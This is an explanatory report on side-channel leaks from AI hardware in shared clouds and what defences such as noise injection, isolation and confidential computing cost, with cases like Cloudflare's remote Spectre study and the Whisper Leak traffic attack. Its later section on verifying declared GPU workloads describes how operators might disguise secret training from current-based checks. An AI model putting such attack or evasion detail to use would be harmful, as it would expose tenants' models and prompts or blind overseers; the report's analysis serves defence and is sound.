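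The FPGA versions have no immediate use on Amazon's cloud. Etim and colleagues point out that Amazon gives each F1 or F2 FPGA to one customer at a time, so an attacker can't yet share the chip. Aegis addresses a leak that exists on current machines, but Lou and colleagues would prefer that AMD fix it in hardware. Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, already hides a virtual machine's counters from the host, so the customer doesn't have to add noise to them.

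## What the protection costs customers

Researchers usually report a defence's overhead as a percentage of run time, throughput or power. A customer notices slower answers, fewer answers per hour or a larger bill, and the same percentage can affect each very differently.

### Run time, throughput and waiting

If a defence makes a job run 25% longer, a customer who rents a GPU by the hour pays for 25% more hours to get the same work done. In a fixed number of hours, the GPU does 1/1.25 = 80% of the work, so throughput falls by only 20%. In general, if run time rises by a fraction *r*, throughput falls by

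$$\frac{r}{1+r}$$

The percentage increase in run time is close to the percentage loss in throughput when the overhead is small (5% more run time means 4.8% less throughput), but a defence that increases run time by 100% reduces throughput by 50%.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured confidential computing on a GPU in Google's cloud. With a 7-billion-parameter model, throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second. They call this a drop of 17.7%, but they divided the difference by the lower figure, and the actual drop is about 15%. The cost per token does rise by 17.7%. At a rent of $2.35 an hour, a million tokens would cost about 45 cents without the protection and 53 cents with it.

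Some responses can take much longer than the average delay suggests. With the exponential random delays that Sun and Xiao tested, one response in a hundred is delayed by at least 4.6 times the average. That is 0.7 seconds when the average delay is 0.15 seconds, but 23 seconds when it is 4.9 seconds. Padding based on predictions adds less delay. Sun and Xiao report that Isonomy adds at most 0.25 seconds to the 90th-percentile first-token time, the time within which 90% of responses start.

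A small loss of throughput can also cause a long wait when a service is busy. In the simplest queueing model, the average response time is one divided by the spare capacity. A service that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 8 takes half a second to respond on average. If a defence cuts its capacity by 10%, to 9 a second, the average doubles to one second. Wang and colleagues saw a larger effect in a 30-billion-parameter model. With 32 requests in progress, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because only the confidential GPU had reached its limit. With 40 or 50 requests, both were near their limits and the difference was under 10%.

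### The measured overheads side by side

| Defence and source | Hardware | Attacker | Overhead | Protection measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked shuffling, Puškáč and colleagues | ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller | Physical access | 0.49% to 4% more run time than ordinary software shuffling | 50,000 traces gave only a weight's sign; a few hundred gave the whole weight before |
| BlackJack, Ganesan and colleagues | ARM M0+ processor | Physical access | 0.56% more run time, 3.28% more power | Attack failed with 1,000 traces; 30 were enough before |
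| ShuffleV with a buffer of 4, Narkthong and colleagues | Small processor on an FPGA | Physical access | 13.7% more run time | At least 45,000 traces per weight, up from 150 to 670 |
| Maya, Pothukuchi and colleagues | Intel processors | Anyone who can read the power | 47% more run time, about 4% more energy | Program identified 14% of the time (guessing: 9%) |
| Matrix unit always on, Kalyanapu and colleagues | Intel Xeon | Tenant on the same core, or remote user | Up to 12% more power | Stops this leak |
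| Aegis, Lou and colleagues | AMD server processor | Cloud host | 3% to 5% more run time, 7% to 9% more CPU use | Website identified about 2% of the time, down from 98.57% |
| AdvProtego, Yan and colleagues | NVIDIA RTX 4080 | Observer of memory traffic | 0.09% more run time | Layer error rate of 157%, up from 0.1%; no test against retraining |
| Random delays, Sun and Xiao | NVIDIA L40S | Remote user | 0.15 to 4.9 s per response | Advantage cut to 0.1 |
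| Mirage, Yan and Zhang | GPU running an 8-billion-parameter model | Remote user | 0.27 s on suspicious requests | Next-token attack succeeded 0% of the time, down from 33.4% |
| Isonomy, Sun and Xiao | Eight GPUs | Remote user | About 2% less throughput | Advantage of at most 0.07, down from up to 0.98 |
| Separate cache per account, Sun and Xiao | Eight GPUs | Remote user with another account | 5.5% to 20% less throughput | Stops cache leaks between accounts |

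A customer can't choose a defence from this table by overhead alone. BlackJack doesn't protect against a remote user who times responses, and Isonomy doesn't protect against a probe next to the chip. The protection figures aren't directly comparable either, since a number of traces, an error rate and an advantage measure different things. Only some researchers tested attackers who retrained on the protected signal, and without that test a weak defence can look effective at low overhead.

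Overhead also depends heavily on the program. Narkthong and colleagues found that ShuffleV slowed AES encryption by only 3.1%, while dummy instructions slowed it by 81%. Dummy instructions added 26 times as much time as ShuffleV on AES, but only about 3 times as much on the neural-network operation in the table. Results from small processors are even harder to apply to a cloud GPU.

### A 700-watt GPU for a year

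Suppose the company's GPU draws 700 W, the rated maximum for the server version of NVIDIA's H100, all year. Dummy work that adds 5% to its power draws another 35 W, or about 307 kWh a year. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kWh, that costs about $31. Cooling would add somewhat to this.

A defence that instead takes 5% of the GPU's throughput wastes 438 GPU-hours a year. Rental prices vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, an article on a GPU rental company's site, gives a median of about $3.39. AWS charged $5.97 in October 2026 for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). The lost hours cost $1,029 a year at $2.35, $1,485 at $3.39 and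 $2,615 at $5.97.

Losing 5% of throughput therefore costs 34 to 85 times as much as using 5% more power. If electricity cost 30 cents per kWh, the lost time would still cost at least 11 times as much as the extra power. The company would need 461 extra hours to catch up, rather than 438, because the defence also slows work during the extra hours.

This price difference matters when a defence can use either time or power. Keeping Intel's matrix unit fully on uses up to 12% more power but no extra time. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured two settings between fully on and fully off. The first used 8.1% more power and 2.5% more run time, and the second used 5% more power and 11.1% more run time. Keeping the unit fully on uses the most power of these settings but is the cheapest. On a processor that draws about 140 W, 12% is 17 W, or about $15 of electricity a year, while 2.5% more run time costs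 $219 a year even if the server rents for just one dollar an hour.

The calculation changes when the GPU is already at its power limit. Dummy work can't push the total above 700 W, so the electricity bill stays the same, but 35 W no longer go to useful work. Suppose 100 W keep the chip and its memory running whatever the clock speed, which leaves 600 W for computing. If speed were proportional to power, cutting that to 565 W would reduce throughput by 5.8%. Real chips usually lose less, because they need less voltage at a lower clock speed. Power then falls roughly with the cube of the clock speed, so the GPU keeps

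$$\left(\frac{565}{600}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.98$$

of its speed and loses about 2%. At $2.35 an hour, the loss comes to between about $400 and $1,200 a year, compared with $31 when the GPU has power to spare.

How much power a GPU has to spare depends on the job. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 577 to 728 W on a B200 answering requests with a 120-billion-parameter model, and 960 W on B200s training a 41-billion-parameter model. Dummy work would probably slow training more than it would slow answering requests. In a language-model service, it would mainly slow prefill, which draws the most power, so customers would wait longer for the first token.

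The power supply can also limit how many GPUs a data centre runs. If a site has 10 MW for its GPUs, it can run about 14,300 of them at 700 W but only 13,600 at 735 W. The provider loses 4.8% of its capacity even though no GPU has slowed down.

### Who pays

A customer who rents a GPU by the hour pays for any slowdown, because the same job takes more hours. If the customer runs its own noise program, the provider normally pays for the extra electricity, since the hourly price includes power.

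Customers of a shared model service pay per token rather than per GPU-hour. If a defence reduces throughput by 5%, each token costs the provider 5.3% more to produce. The provider can raise its prices, accept a lower profit, let requests queue for longer or tighten its rate limits. It can't always add GPUs to make up the loss. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026.

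If the defence is always on, customers with no secrets to protect also pay for it. Suppose 100 customers each use $1,000 of GPU time a month, and only five of them need protection. If the defence reduces everyone's throughput by 5%, making up the loss costs $5,263 a month in total, or $1,053 for each customer who needs protection. If the provider turns the defence on only for those five, the cost is $53 each.

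A defence can also limit delays for honest users by acting only when someone behaves suspiciously. Yan and Zhang compared Mirage, which works this way, with a simpler rule that pads every sensitive request. An honest user waited 417 milliseconds for the first token under the simpler rule, compared with 150 under Mirage.

### Paying for separate hardware

Renting a whole GPU costs nothing extra if the company already needs one, but it is expensive for a small service that has to run all day. Suppose a provider sold a seventh of an H100 for a seventh of the contract price, about 34 cents an hour. Moving to a whole GPU would add $17,600 a year, while a noise defence that slowed the slice by 5% would waste about $150 of GPU time a year. A job that can wait costs the same either way if it can use the whole GPU for one hour instead of a seventh of it for seven hours, and on the whole GPU it shares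 the hardware with no other customer.

Some leaks pass between GPUs or through the rest of the server, so a cautious customer might want the whole machine. At the AWS price, eight H100s cost $47.76 an hour, or about $418,000 a year. A customer who needs only one of them would pay about $366,000 of that to stop anyone else from using the other seven. Large clouds also charge more per GPU than small ones, between about $6.88 and $12.29 an hour for an H100 in June 2026, according to GPUPriceBook's *Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (2026). It attributes the higher price to large clouds selling H100s only in machines of eight, but that can't be the full explanation, because the Google machine that Wang and colleagues used had a single H100.

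Separate caches need no special hardware, but they can increase the number of GPUs a service needs. In a test by Yan and Zhang with an 8-billion-parameter model, a service with a separate cache for each tenant could handle about 14 requests a second. With Mirage, which keeps one shared cache, it handled about 1.6 times as many. A provider would need about 60% more GPUs to make up that difference, far more than it would need to offset the 5.5% to 20% losses in Sun and Xiao's tests. If customers have almost no text in common, separate caches need almost no extra GPUs.

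### Confidential computing

Confidential computing encrypts data in the processor's memory and on the links to the GPU. Four groups published measurements on recent NVIDIA GPUs in 2026. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports tests of Hopper and Blackwell chips for Tinfoil. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives the company's own figures. In the table, "tuned" means the software includes changes made for confidential computing.

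| Test | GPU | Software | Overhead when answering requests | Throughput lost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100 (Hopper) | Not specified | 15% to 17.5% less throughput | Not tested |
| Verma and Drean | H200 (Hopper) | Mostly untuned | About 14% under heavy load | 18% to 32% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 (Blackwell) | Untuned | About 25% to 30% under heavy load | 21% to 30% |
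| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | Untuned | 34% to 39% less throughput | Not tested |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | Tuned | About 1% to 3% less throughput | About 10% to 13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 (Blackwell) | Tuned | 1.0% to 7.5% less throughput | Not tested |

The range is wide mainly because of software. The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, but every command from the processor has to cross an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds per kernel launch. In one test, the software launched about 185 kernels per decoding step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51.

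Software can avoid most of these crossings with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernels that the GPU replays after a single command. In a simplified model of decoding, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. The other main fix, used in tuned software, is to have a separate worker copy each new token back to the processor, because in confidential mode this small copy can block the program that schedules the GPU's work.

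The protection slows light loads the most. With a single request on eight B300s and untuned software, Verma and Drean found that the time between tokens rose by 118%. With 32 long requests at once, it rose by 49%, because each encrypted command started more useful work. Guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together normally saves time, but on one Blackwell GPU it roughly tripled the overhead, to about 70%, because it needs more exchanges with the CPU.

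These figures deserve some caution because NVIDIA sells the chips, and Tinfoil and Confidential.ai, where Asad and Grunseid work, sell confidential services. However, Tinfoil published some of the least favorable results, and they agree fairly well with the others for untuned software. A customer who can't tune the software should expect an overhead closer to 15% to 40% than to 3%. On the H100 in Google's cloud, the measured losses come to about $3,100 to $3,600 of GPU time a year at the $2.35 rate. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15% to 25% spare capacity.

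Confidential computing can increase the energy used per token even when it lowers a GPU's power draw. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests with untuned software, power fell from 687 to 543 W while throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second. By those figures, each token took 29% more energy. Asad and Grunseid say that confidential computing doesn't increase energy use, because a GPU that waits more draws less power, but this reasoning doesn't account for the lower throughput.

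### What encryption leaves exposed

Confidential computing doesn't replace the defences in the earlier table. Verma and Drean explain that data inside the GPU's own memory and arithmetic units is not encrypted, because those parts lie within the protected boundary. Power draw and heat therefore still depend on what the GPU is computing. A remote user can still time responses, and a host can still see when encrypted data crosses a link and how much.

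The processor's protections also have gaps. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a paper on private data analysis, explains that AMD's encrypted virtual machines don't stop the host from tracking which pages of memory a program uses. It also describes leaks through the encrypted data. AMD's scheme encrypts each value according to its location, so a host that sees the same encrypted value reappear in one place can infer that the program wrote the same data again. Kalyanapu and colleagues report that the matrix-unit leak crosses the boundaries of virtual machines and of enclaves, which are protected areas inside a processor.

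NVIDIA's confidential mode disables the GPU's fine-grained timers and profiling tools to limit side channels. Customers can't use them either, which makes it harder to find out why a model runs slowly.

A company that wants protection against both direct access by the host and side channels may need encryption and noise together, and each reduces performance. If encryption reduces throughput by 3% and a noise program adds 4.4% to run time, total throughput falls by about 7%. If encryption reduces throughput by 15%, the total drop with the same noise program is over 18%.

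Noise injection and confidential mode can also increase each other's overhead. In the earlier example, 300 dummy kernels of 5 microseconds each added 1.5 milliseconds to a token that took 20. If each launch takes another 12 microseconds in confidential mode, the dummy kernels add 5.1 milliseconds, and the overhead rises from 7.5% to about 25%. Recording the dummy kernels in a CUDA graph would avoid most of the extra launch time, but a graph repeats the same sequence every time, so the defender would have to vary how much work each recorded kernel does to keep the noise random.

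### Costs that nobody has measured

No one seems to have published a measurement of hardware noise on a busy data-centre GPU serving a large language model. Mohammadi and colleagues say that injecting noise increases energy use, but most of the evidence on how much comes from small processors, FPGAs and consumer cards. Recent work on commercial AI chips also concentrates on small devices. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) protected a chip made for such devices by training several equivalent versions of each layer's weights and combining them at random. For most of the network, the leak fell below the usual TVLA threshold, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. They describe the overhead as moderate, but a test on a small device running one model is little evidence of the overhead on a GPU shared by hundreds of requests.

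The studies of confidential computing also don't cover everything a customer would notice. Wang and colleagues report averages and medians but not the slowest 1% of responses. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long a confidential machine takes to start and prove that it is running the right software. They also left out services that do prefill and decode on separate machines, where confidential mode blocks the usual fast route for moving the KV cache. The overhead of using noise and confidential computing together on a GPU is unknown, so the combined figures above are only estimates.

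A company could measure the overhead for its own model by replaying the same requests with the defence on and off, and recording tokens per second, the slowest responses and the power at the supply cable. One pair of runs wouldn't be enough to detect a small overhead, because single runs in Asad and Grunseid's tests varied by about 2 percentage points. If that is the standard deviation of each measured overhead, the company would need 16 pairs of runs to reduce the standard error of the average to half a percentage point.

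## How cloud providers choose between noise, isolation and doing nothing

Nobody has published evidence that a large cloud provider or GPU maker injects noise into the power, heat or timing of AI chips. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no GPU manufacturer that protected against the power and temperature leaks they exploited. Intel comes closest, but its filter only randomises the energy readings of ordinary processors. Providers mostly separate customers or withhold measurements, and leave customers to deal with the remaining leaks.

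### What the large providers separate and withhold

On ordinary processors, the large clouds try to keep two customers from using one core at the same time. *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)* reports that AWS gives virtual machines their own L1 and L2 caches, the small, fast memories inside a core. Microsoft's documentation describes an Azure scheduler with a similar purpose. But the cores of a processor still share the last-level cache, and attackers can time accesses to it too. AWS, Microsoft and Google also rent whole servers to single customers, usually for more money.

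AWS and Google Cloud wrote their time-slicing instructions for customers who run their own clusters, so the strangers sharing a time-sliced GPU are often users of the same customer. That customer then has to decide how well to isolate them. With AWS's fractional GPUs, by contrast, AWS itself divides the chip.

AWS also restricts measurements. Daneshmand and colleagues report that it disables hardware performance counters on shared machines for security reasons, and offers them only on dedicated ones. GPU power and temperature readings are harder to divide among tenants. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that they come straight from physical sensors, which MIG can't virtualise, so a provider must either show a tenant the figure for the whole chip or hide it.

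Chip makers promise little about side channels. Intel and NVIDIA showed this in their replies about zero-skipping, and NVIDIA also showed it in its reply about the leak between MIG instances. AWS says that provider and tenant share responsibility for security. A company with a secret model should therefore assume that it must protect the model from these leaks itself, unless its contract makes someone else responsible.

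### NVIDIA's advice to switch off telemetry

NVIDIA advised Chaudhuri and colleagues that providers should disable telemetry for sensitive uses. It also approved publication of the attack and offered to credit the team on its product security page. NVIDIA said it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose, so customers may get more readings in future.

When a model slows down, customers use power and temperature readings to tell whether the GPU has reached a limit or is waiting for data. Without these readings, they depend on the provider to notice a failing fan and can't check how much energy a job used. Hiding performance counters also makes it harder for customers to detect attacks, because most detection tools rely on those counters.

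AWS's rule for counters would work reasonably well for GPU sensors. A customer who rents the whole GPU sees only its own activity in the readings, so hiding them from that customer protects nobody. On a shared GPU, the combined reading leaks information about other customers and has limited use for energy accounting.

### Cloudflare's review of a defence based on timers

Cloudflare has documented its choice between these defences in unusual detail. Its Workers service runs small programs for thousands of customers inside a single process, because separate processes take longer to start and to switch between. These programs run on CPUs rather than GPUs, and the customers share far more with each other than two tenants on separate GPUs would.

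The main danger is Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit how processors save time. A processor predicts which way a program will branch and runs ahead. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache. An attacker can make the processor fetch data from a location that depends on a secret, then time cache accesses to work out the secret.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) said that no complete defence against Spectre was known, and that the company aimed to make attacks impractical. Cloudflare froze each program's clock while it ran, updating it only when the program sent or received data. It also banned extra threads, which an attacker could use as a clock. Software monitored performance counters and moved suspicious programs into separate processes. *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation*, which introduced this detector, reported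 false alarms for 0.61% of programs. The best attack then known read 2 bits a minute.

Cloudflare reassessed the danger in 2024 and 2025, according to its post *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* (2026). *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Cloudflare and the University of Edinburgh, describes the results. The team attacked only its own programs on the live service and read up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate, with 99.16% accuracy. At that speed, reading a 128-bit key takes about 11 seconds instead of more than an hour. About one bit would be wrong on average, which an attacker could correct by reading the key a few more times.

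Freezing the clock failed because a program could get the time from another machine. Even a machine more than 1,200 km away could time events to within hundreds of microseconds. The difference between a cached and an uncached read is much smaller than that, so Schwarzl and colleagues repeated the effect until the total difference was large enough to measure. The total delay grew in proportion to the number of repetitions, so a coarser clock only slows the attack, as with Intel's matrix unit. They conclude that nothing can stop this kind of timer if programs may connect to other machines.

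Natural noise from other customers' work slowed the attack but did not stop it, as the averaging law predicts. The team measured a positive timing difference in all 253 sessions over 28 hours, with a median of 1.17 milliseconds. On busy afternoons the difference shrank and fewer sessions succeeded, and after midnight it grew again. The rate of 12 bits a second came from tests at night, when the processor was only 10% to 25% busy.

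The detector also failed, because it moved a suspicious program only after the program finished, and an attacker could keep one running for more than 20 hours. The attacker's messages to the outside clock also changed the counters, which made the program look harmless. Cloudflare calls this a limitation of its implementation, while the paper calls it a fundamental weakness of the approach, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026). The paper is more convincing about the counters, because an attacker who controls a program's network traffic can keep distorting any measure that depends on that traffic.

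Cloudflare improved the detector, but its main response was stronger isolation. It adopted a sandbox that replaces full memory addresses with short offsets, so a program can refer only to memory in its own area. It also used memory protection keys, a processor feature that blocks a program from memory marked with a different key. Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* that processors offer up to 15 keys, of which about 12 were free. If Cloudflare assigned keys at random, the hardware would block 92% of attempts, because an attacker would share a given victim's key only one time in 12. Cloudflare now rotates the keys so that no two sandboxes within 32 GiB of each other have the same one.

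Corry and Gupta report that Cloudflare hired an outside firm, Igalia, to change the JavaScript engine. Each sandbox reserves 8 GiB of address space, and a process has only 128 TiB, enough for at most 16,384 sandboxes even with perfect packing. Cloudflare wanted to keep its prices low, so it changed how it packs the sandboxes instead of running fewer customers on each machine. Corry and Gupta don't say whether programs run more slowly as a result. Schwarzl and colleagues warn that other forms of Spectre may still work.

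### Where providers did deploy noise

AI providers have added noise to streamed answers, though this defends against a network side channel rather than a hardware one. Most services send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text, but an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can still record the size and timing of each piece.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether such an observer could recognise the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 language models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering traffic and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier finds most of the target conversations and raises few false alarms. Guessing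 would score about 50% on their data, and the attack scored above 98% on 17 of the 28 models.

If only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, an observer could find an estimated 5% to 20% of those conversations without a false alarm for 17 models. This estimate is projected from a much smaller sample, but it suggests that a government could use the method for surveillance.

Noise helped only a little. Random padding, which adds a varying number of characters to each piece, lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. McDonald and Bar Or also tried injecting extra packets, but none of the three methods gave complete protection. Padding can't hide when each piece arrives, and for one small GPT-4.1 model that Microsoft hosts, timing alone gave a score of 84.0%, compared with 91.0% for size alone. The attack also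 improved with more training data, so a better-funded observer might exceed these scores.

OpenAI added a field of random characters to the pieces of its streamed answers, and Microsoft did the same on Azure. OpenAI includes the field by default but lets API customers switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network.

The providers had good reasons to accept partial protection here. Padding adds a few bytes and uses no GPU time. Batching is more noticeable. If a model takes 20 milliseconds per token and the service waits for five tokens, the first text appears 80 milliseconds later. Providers couldn't use isolation because they don't control the networks between themselves and their users. Adding noise to a GPU's power draw uses much more expensive resources, and a provider can often avoid the need for it by giving the customer the whole chip.

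### Simpler failures

A provider's strongest reason to do nothing about side channels is that attackers have easier ways in. Drean writes that most breaches come from phishing, unpatched software or exposed passwords, because side-channel attacks are sensitive to noise and depend on the details of the hardware. According to The Hacker News, Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the Spectre weakness in the previous three years. That is weak evidence, because Cloudflare's detector missed the new attack and an attacker who only measures time leaves few traces.

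Evidence of simpler failures is easier to find. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Neoclouds are young companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Between April and July 2026, the firm tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, using only known weaknesses and methods.

One provider gave its customers a monitoring dashboard whose key gave access to every tenant's records. The testers could use it to see how busy other customers' GPUs were, how many requests their language models received, and how long the first token took. The customers included banks, phone companies and a national intelligence agency. This provider's customers could look up that information directly, while Kim and colleagues needed carefully timed loops to learn much less about a neighbour's GPU.

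Another provider had misconfigured the network between its machines, which exposed 532 machine names and endpoints, including other customers'. At a third, the testers combined several weaknesses to run their own code in another tenant's environment. The testers owned both environments, but another tenant on that system sold language-model answers to the public. Adding noise to the power draw would not have protected that company's weights or its users' prompts from such an attack.

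SemiAnalysis sells research on these providers. It doesn't say how many of the 25 had each flaw, so we can't calculate a failure rate from its tests. The providers fixed the problems or confirmed that they had fixed them.

Better-known companies have had similar problems. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang and exposed parts of the KV cache across requests. Delaying responses to hide cache hits doesn't help if the engine exposes the cache itself. A month before that report, Cloudflare disclosed in *How Cloudflare addressed a cross-tenant data exposure vulnerability in Containers* (2026) that customers could have seen data left on disks by earlier jobs.

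Suppose a company would lose $10 million if someone stole its model, and it puts the chance of theft at 5% a year. If one theft in 50 would involve a hardware side channel, the expected loss from side channels is $10,000 a year. Noise that takes 5% of the throughput of 100 GPUs would cost about $103,000 a year at the contract price used earlier, so it wouldn't be worth buying even if it stopped every side-channel theft. If side channels accounted for one theft in four, the expected loss would be $125,000 a year, and noise that stopped them all would be worth buying. These probabilities are guesses. The share of thefts that use side channels, and therefore the result, depends heavily on how well the provider has blocked other kinds of theft.

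### Secrets that outlast the fixes

The case for acting early is that side channels take a long time to fix. Drean thinks such attacks are currently hard to carry out, but argues that removing the side channels will require deep changes to hardware, coordinated across the industry. A provider that buys GPUs today will probably use them for years. If researchers find a leak that software can't close, the provider can add noise, isolate customers or accept the leak until it replaces the chips.

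Daneshmand and colleagues argue that cloud providers have little reason to install patches that slow their machines when customers can't tell whether they are under attack. They cite cache attacks and versions of Spectre that still work despite existing patches. They have an interest in this argument because they are presenting a defence that customers can run themselves, but they are right that customers can rarely check.

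Attacks also improve over time. Cloudflare's 2021 defence was out of date within five years. This threatens long-lived model weights more than prompts, because a later attack can't measure a prompt that the GPU has already processed unless someone kept a recording.

### What tenants can do alone

Some customers can protect themselves without waiting for the provider. Daneshmand and colleagues built PDM, a program that detects cache attacks by using the attackers' own methods. It reads a sensitive piece of the customer's memory, waits, and reads it again. If the second read is slow, somebody may have pushed the data out of the cache in between. It also removes the data from the cache, waits, and then reads it. If that read is fast, something has fetched the data, possibly a Spectre attack.

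PDM then responds in two stages. A fast classifier turns on a mild defence that disguises the pattern of cache use. A slower classifier checks the alarm and either turns the defence off or encrypts the secret in memory. The first stage leaves about 7 milliseconds to react, which is enough because these attacks usually need seconds or minutes in a noisy cloud.

PDM detected at least 98.63% of attacks on AWS Fargate, where customers can't rent dedicated hardware, and raised false alarms at most 0.83% of the time. Real attacks are rare, so most alarms would still be false, which is why PDM responds mildly at first. It added at most 2.47% overhead on standard processor benchmarks. Like Mirage, it keeps overhead low by using its main defence only when something looks suspicious.

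PDM covers only processor caches. It can't detect someone reading a GPU's power sensor, because reading a sensor doesn't disturb the victim's memory. For GPUs, a customer can run its own noise program or rent the whole chip. A company that runs its own model service can also avoid running other people's code, as Tinfoil does. Drean adds that Tinfoil never shares a core between security domains and regularly replaces the keys that encrypt users' connections. These measures keep other tenants off the chip, but they suit a company that controls its whole service better than one that rents out computing.

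### Noise and the people who check workloads

Noise that hides a model from spies may also hide it from inspectors. Researchers have proposed international AI agreements in which companies declare what their chips are doing and an outside verifier checks for secret training. One way to check is to measure the current a GPU draws.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether current measurements can reveal undeclared work on an NVIDIA H200. A probe clamped to the GPU's power cable took about 200,000 readings a second, for a total of 23.4 hours. Kimpson trained a model only on recordings of declared work (prefill, decode and idling), with no examples of secret training. The model flagged any five-second stretch that looked different from those recordings.

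Kimpson tried to disguise training by alternating it with normal requests, running both at once, varying the timing of the training steps, padding, and lowering the GPU's power limit. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the disguised training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between normal requests, usually within about 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A classifier that learned from examples of training did slightly worse, catching only 76% of one run with varied timing.

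Simple noise therefore didn't hide training in this experiment. But Kimpson used only one small model on one GPU, and didn't test an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the check. Kimpson also cites earlier studies in which detection by trained classifiers fell as low as 43% against a method that dilutes the training with other work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, extend the idea to a simulated data centre and consider what it would cost an operator to avoid detection.

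An honest provider's noise could set off Kimpson's check, which flags anything undeclared. The check was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran other heavy work, such as plain matrix multiplication, the kind of dummy work a provider might use as noise. The provider would have to declare the noise and let the verifier record it.

But a verifier who accepts more varied behaviour as normal may stop noticing training. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of a separate set of declared recordings would exceed it. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 in that set raised the threshold so much that the check missed one of the disguised runs completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. Declared noise might have a similar effect if the verifier's model didn't learn it properly, though nobody has tested this.

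If a defence like Maya made power follow a random target perfectly, no observer, including the verifier, could tell secret training from normal requests. The verifier might be able to subtract the noise if the provider shared the random numbers in advance, but could not recover activity that the controller had removed from the power draw. Isolation and hidden telemetry keep information from other tenants without changing the current in the cable, so a provider that expects inspections has a good reason to prefer them.

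### Who gets the protection

A provider that decides to offer protection still has to decide which customers get it.

| Option | Existing example | Who pays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | OpenAI's padding, on by default | Everyone | Customers without secrets pay too |
| Opt-in | A noise program the customer runs | Customers who switch it on | Many won't know they need it |
| Priced tier | Confidential machines | Customers who choose the tier | Providers may leave the basic tier weak |
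| Isolation for sensitive customers | Whole servers for AI labs | Usually the customer | Expensive for small jobs |

Always-on noise makes sense when it adds as little overhead as a few bytes of padding. In the earlier example, where five of 100 customers needed noise, running it for everyone added about 20 times as much overhead per customer who needed it as running it for only those five. But always-on noise also doesn't reveal which customers have something to hide. If only those five run noise programs, a host or neighbour may recognise the noise and know whom to target.

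Cloud providers can sell isolation as well as noise in a paid tier. According to Cloudflare's *security model*, the company runs several copies of its software on each machine and separates customers by how much it trusts them, so a free account doesn't share a process with a large business customer. This costs Cloudflare little, since it only has to place customers more carefully. But free users share a process with other free accounts, which are the easiest for an attacker to open.

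The largest AI developers generally choose isolation. According to Nanos and colleagues, these developers rent bare-metal clusters (whole machines without the provider's virtualisation software) and usually give the provider only read access to their systems. Renting whole machines makes sense for a company that already needs thousands of GPUs, because it can fill every machine it rents. This arrangement also limits what the provider's staff can do through software.

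Even a customer who rents a whole machine may not get a clean one. Many GPU servers have a network card that contains a small computer with its own operating system. Nanos and colleagues found at least one machine on which the customer could reach that computer. Wiping the server's disks does not reset the card, so a provider that sells isolation should reinstall the card's software between customers. For most providers, this kind of work will protect secret models more than random noise would.
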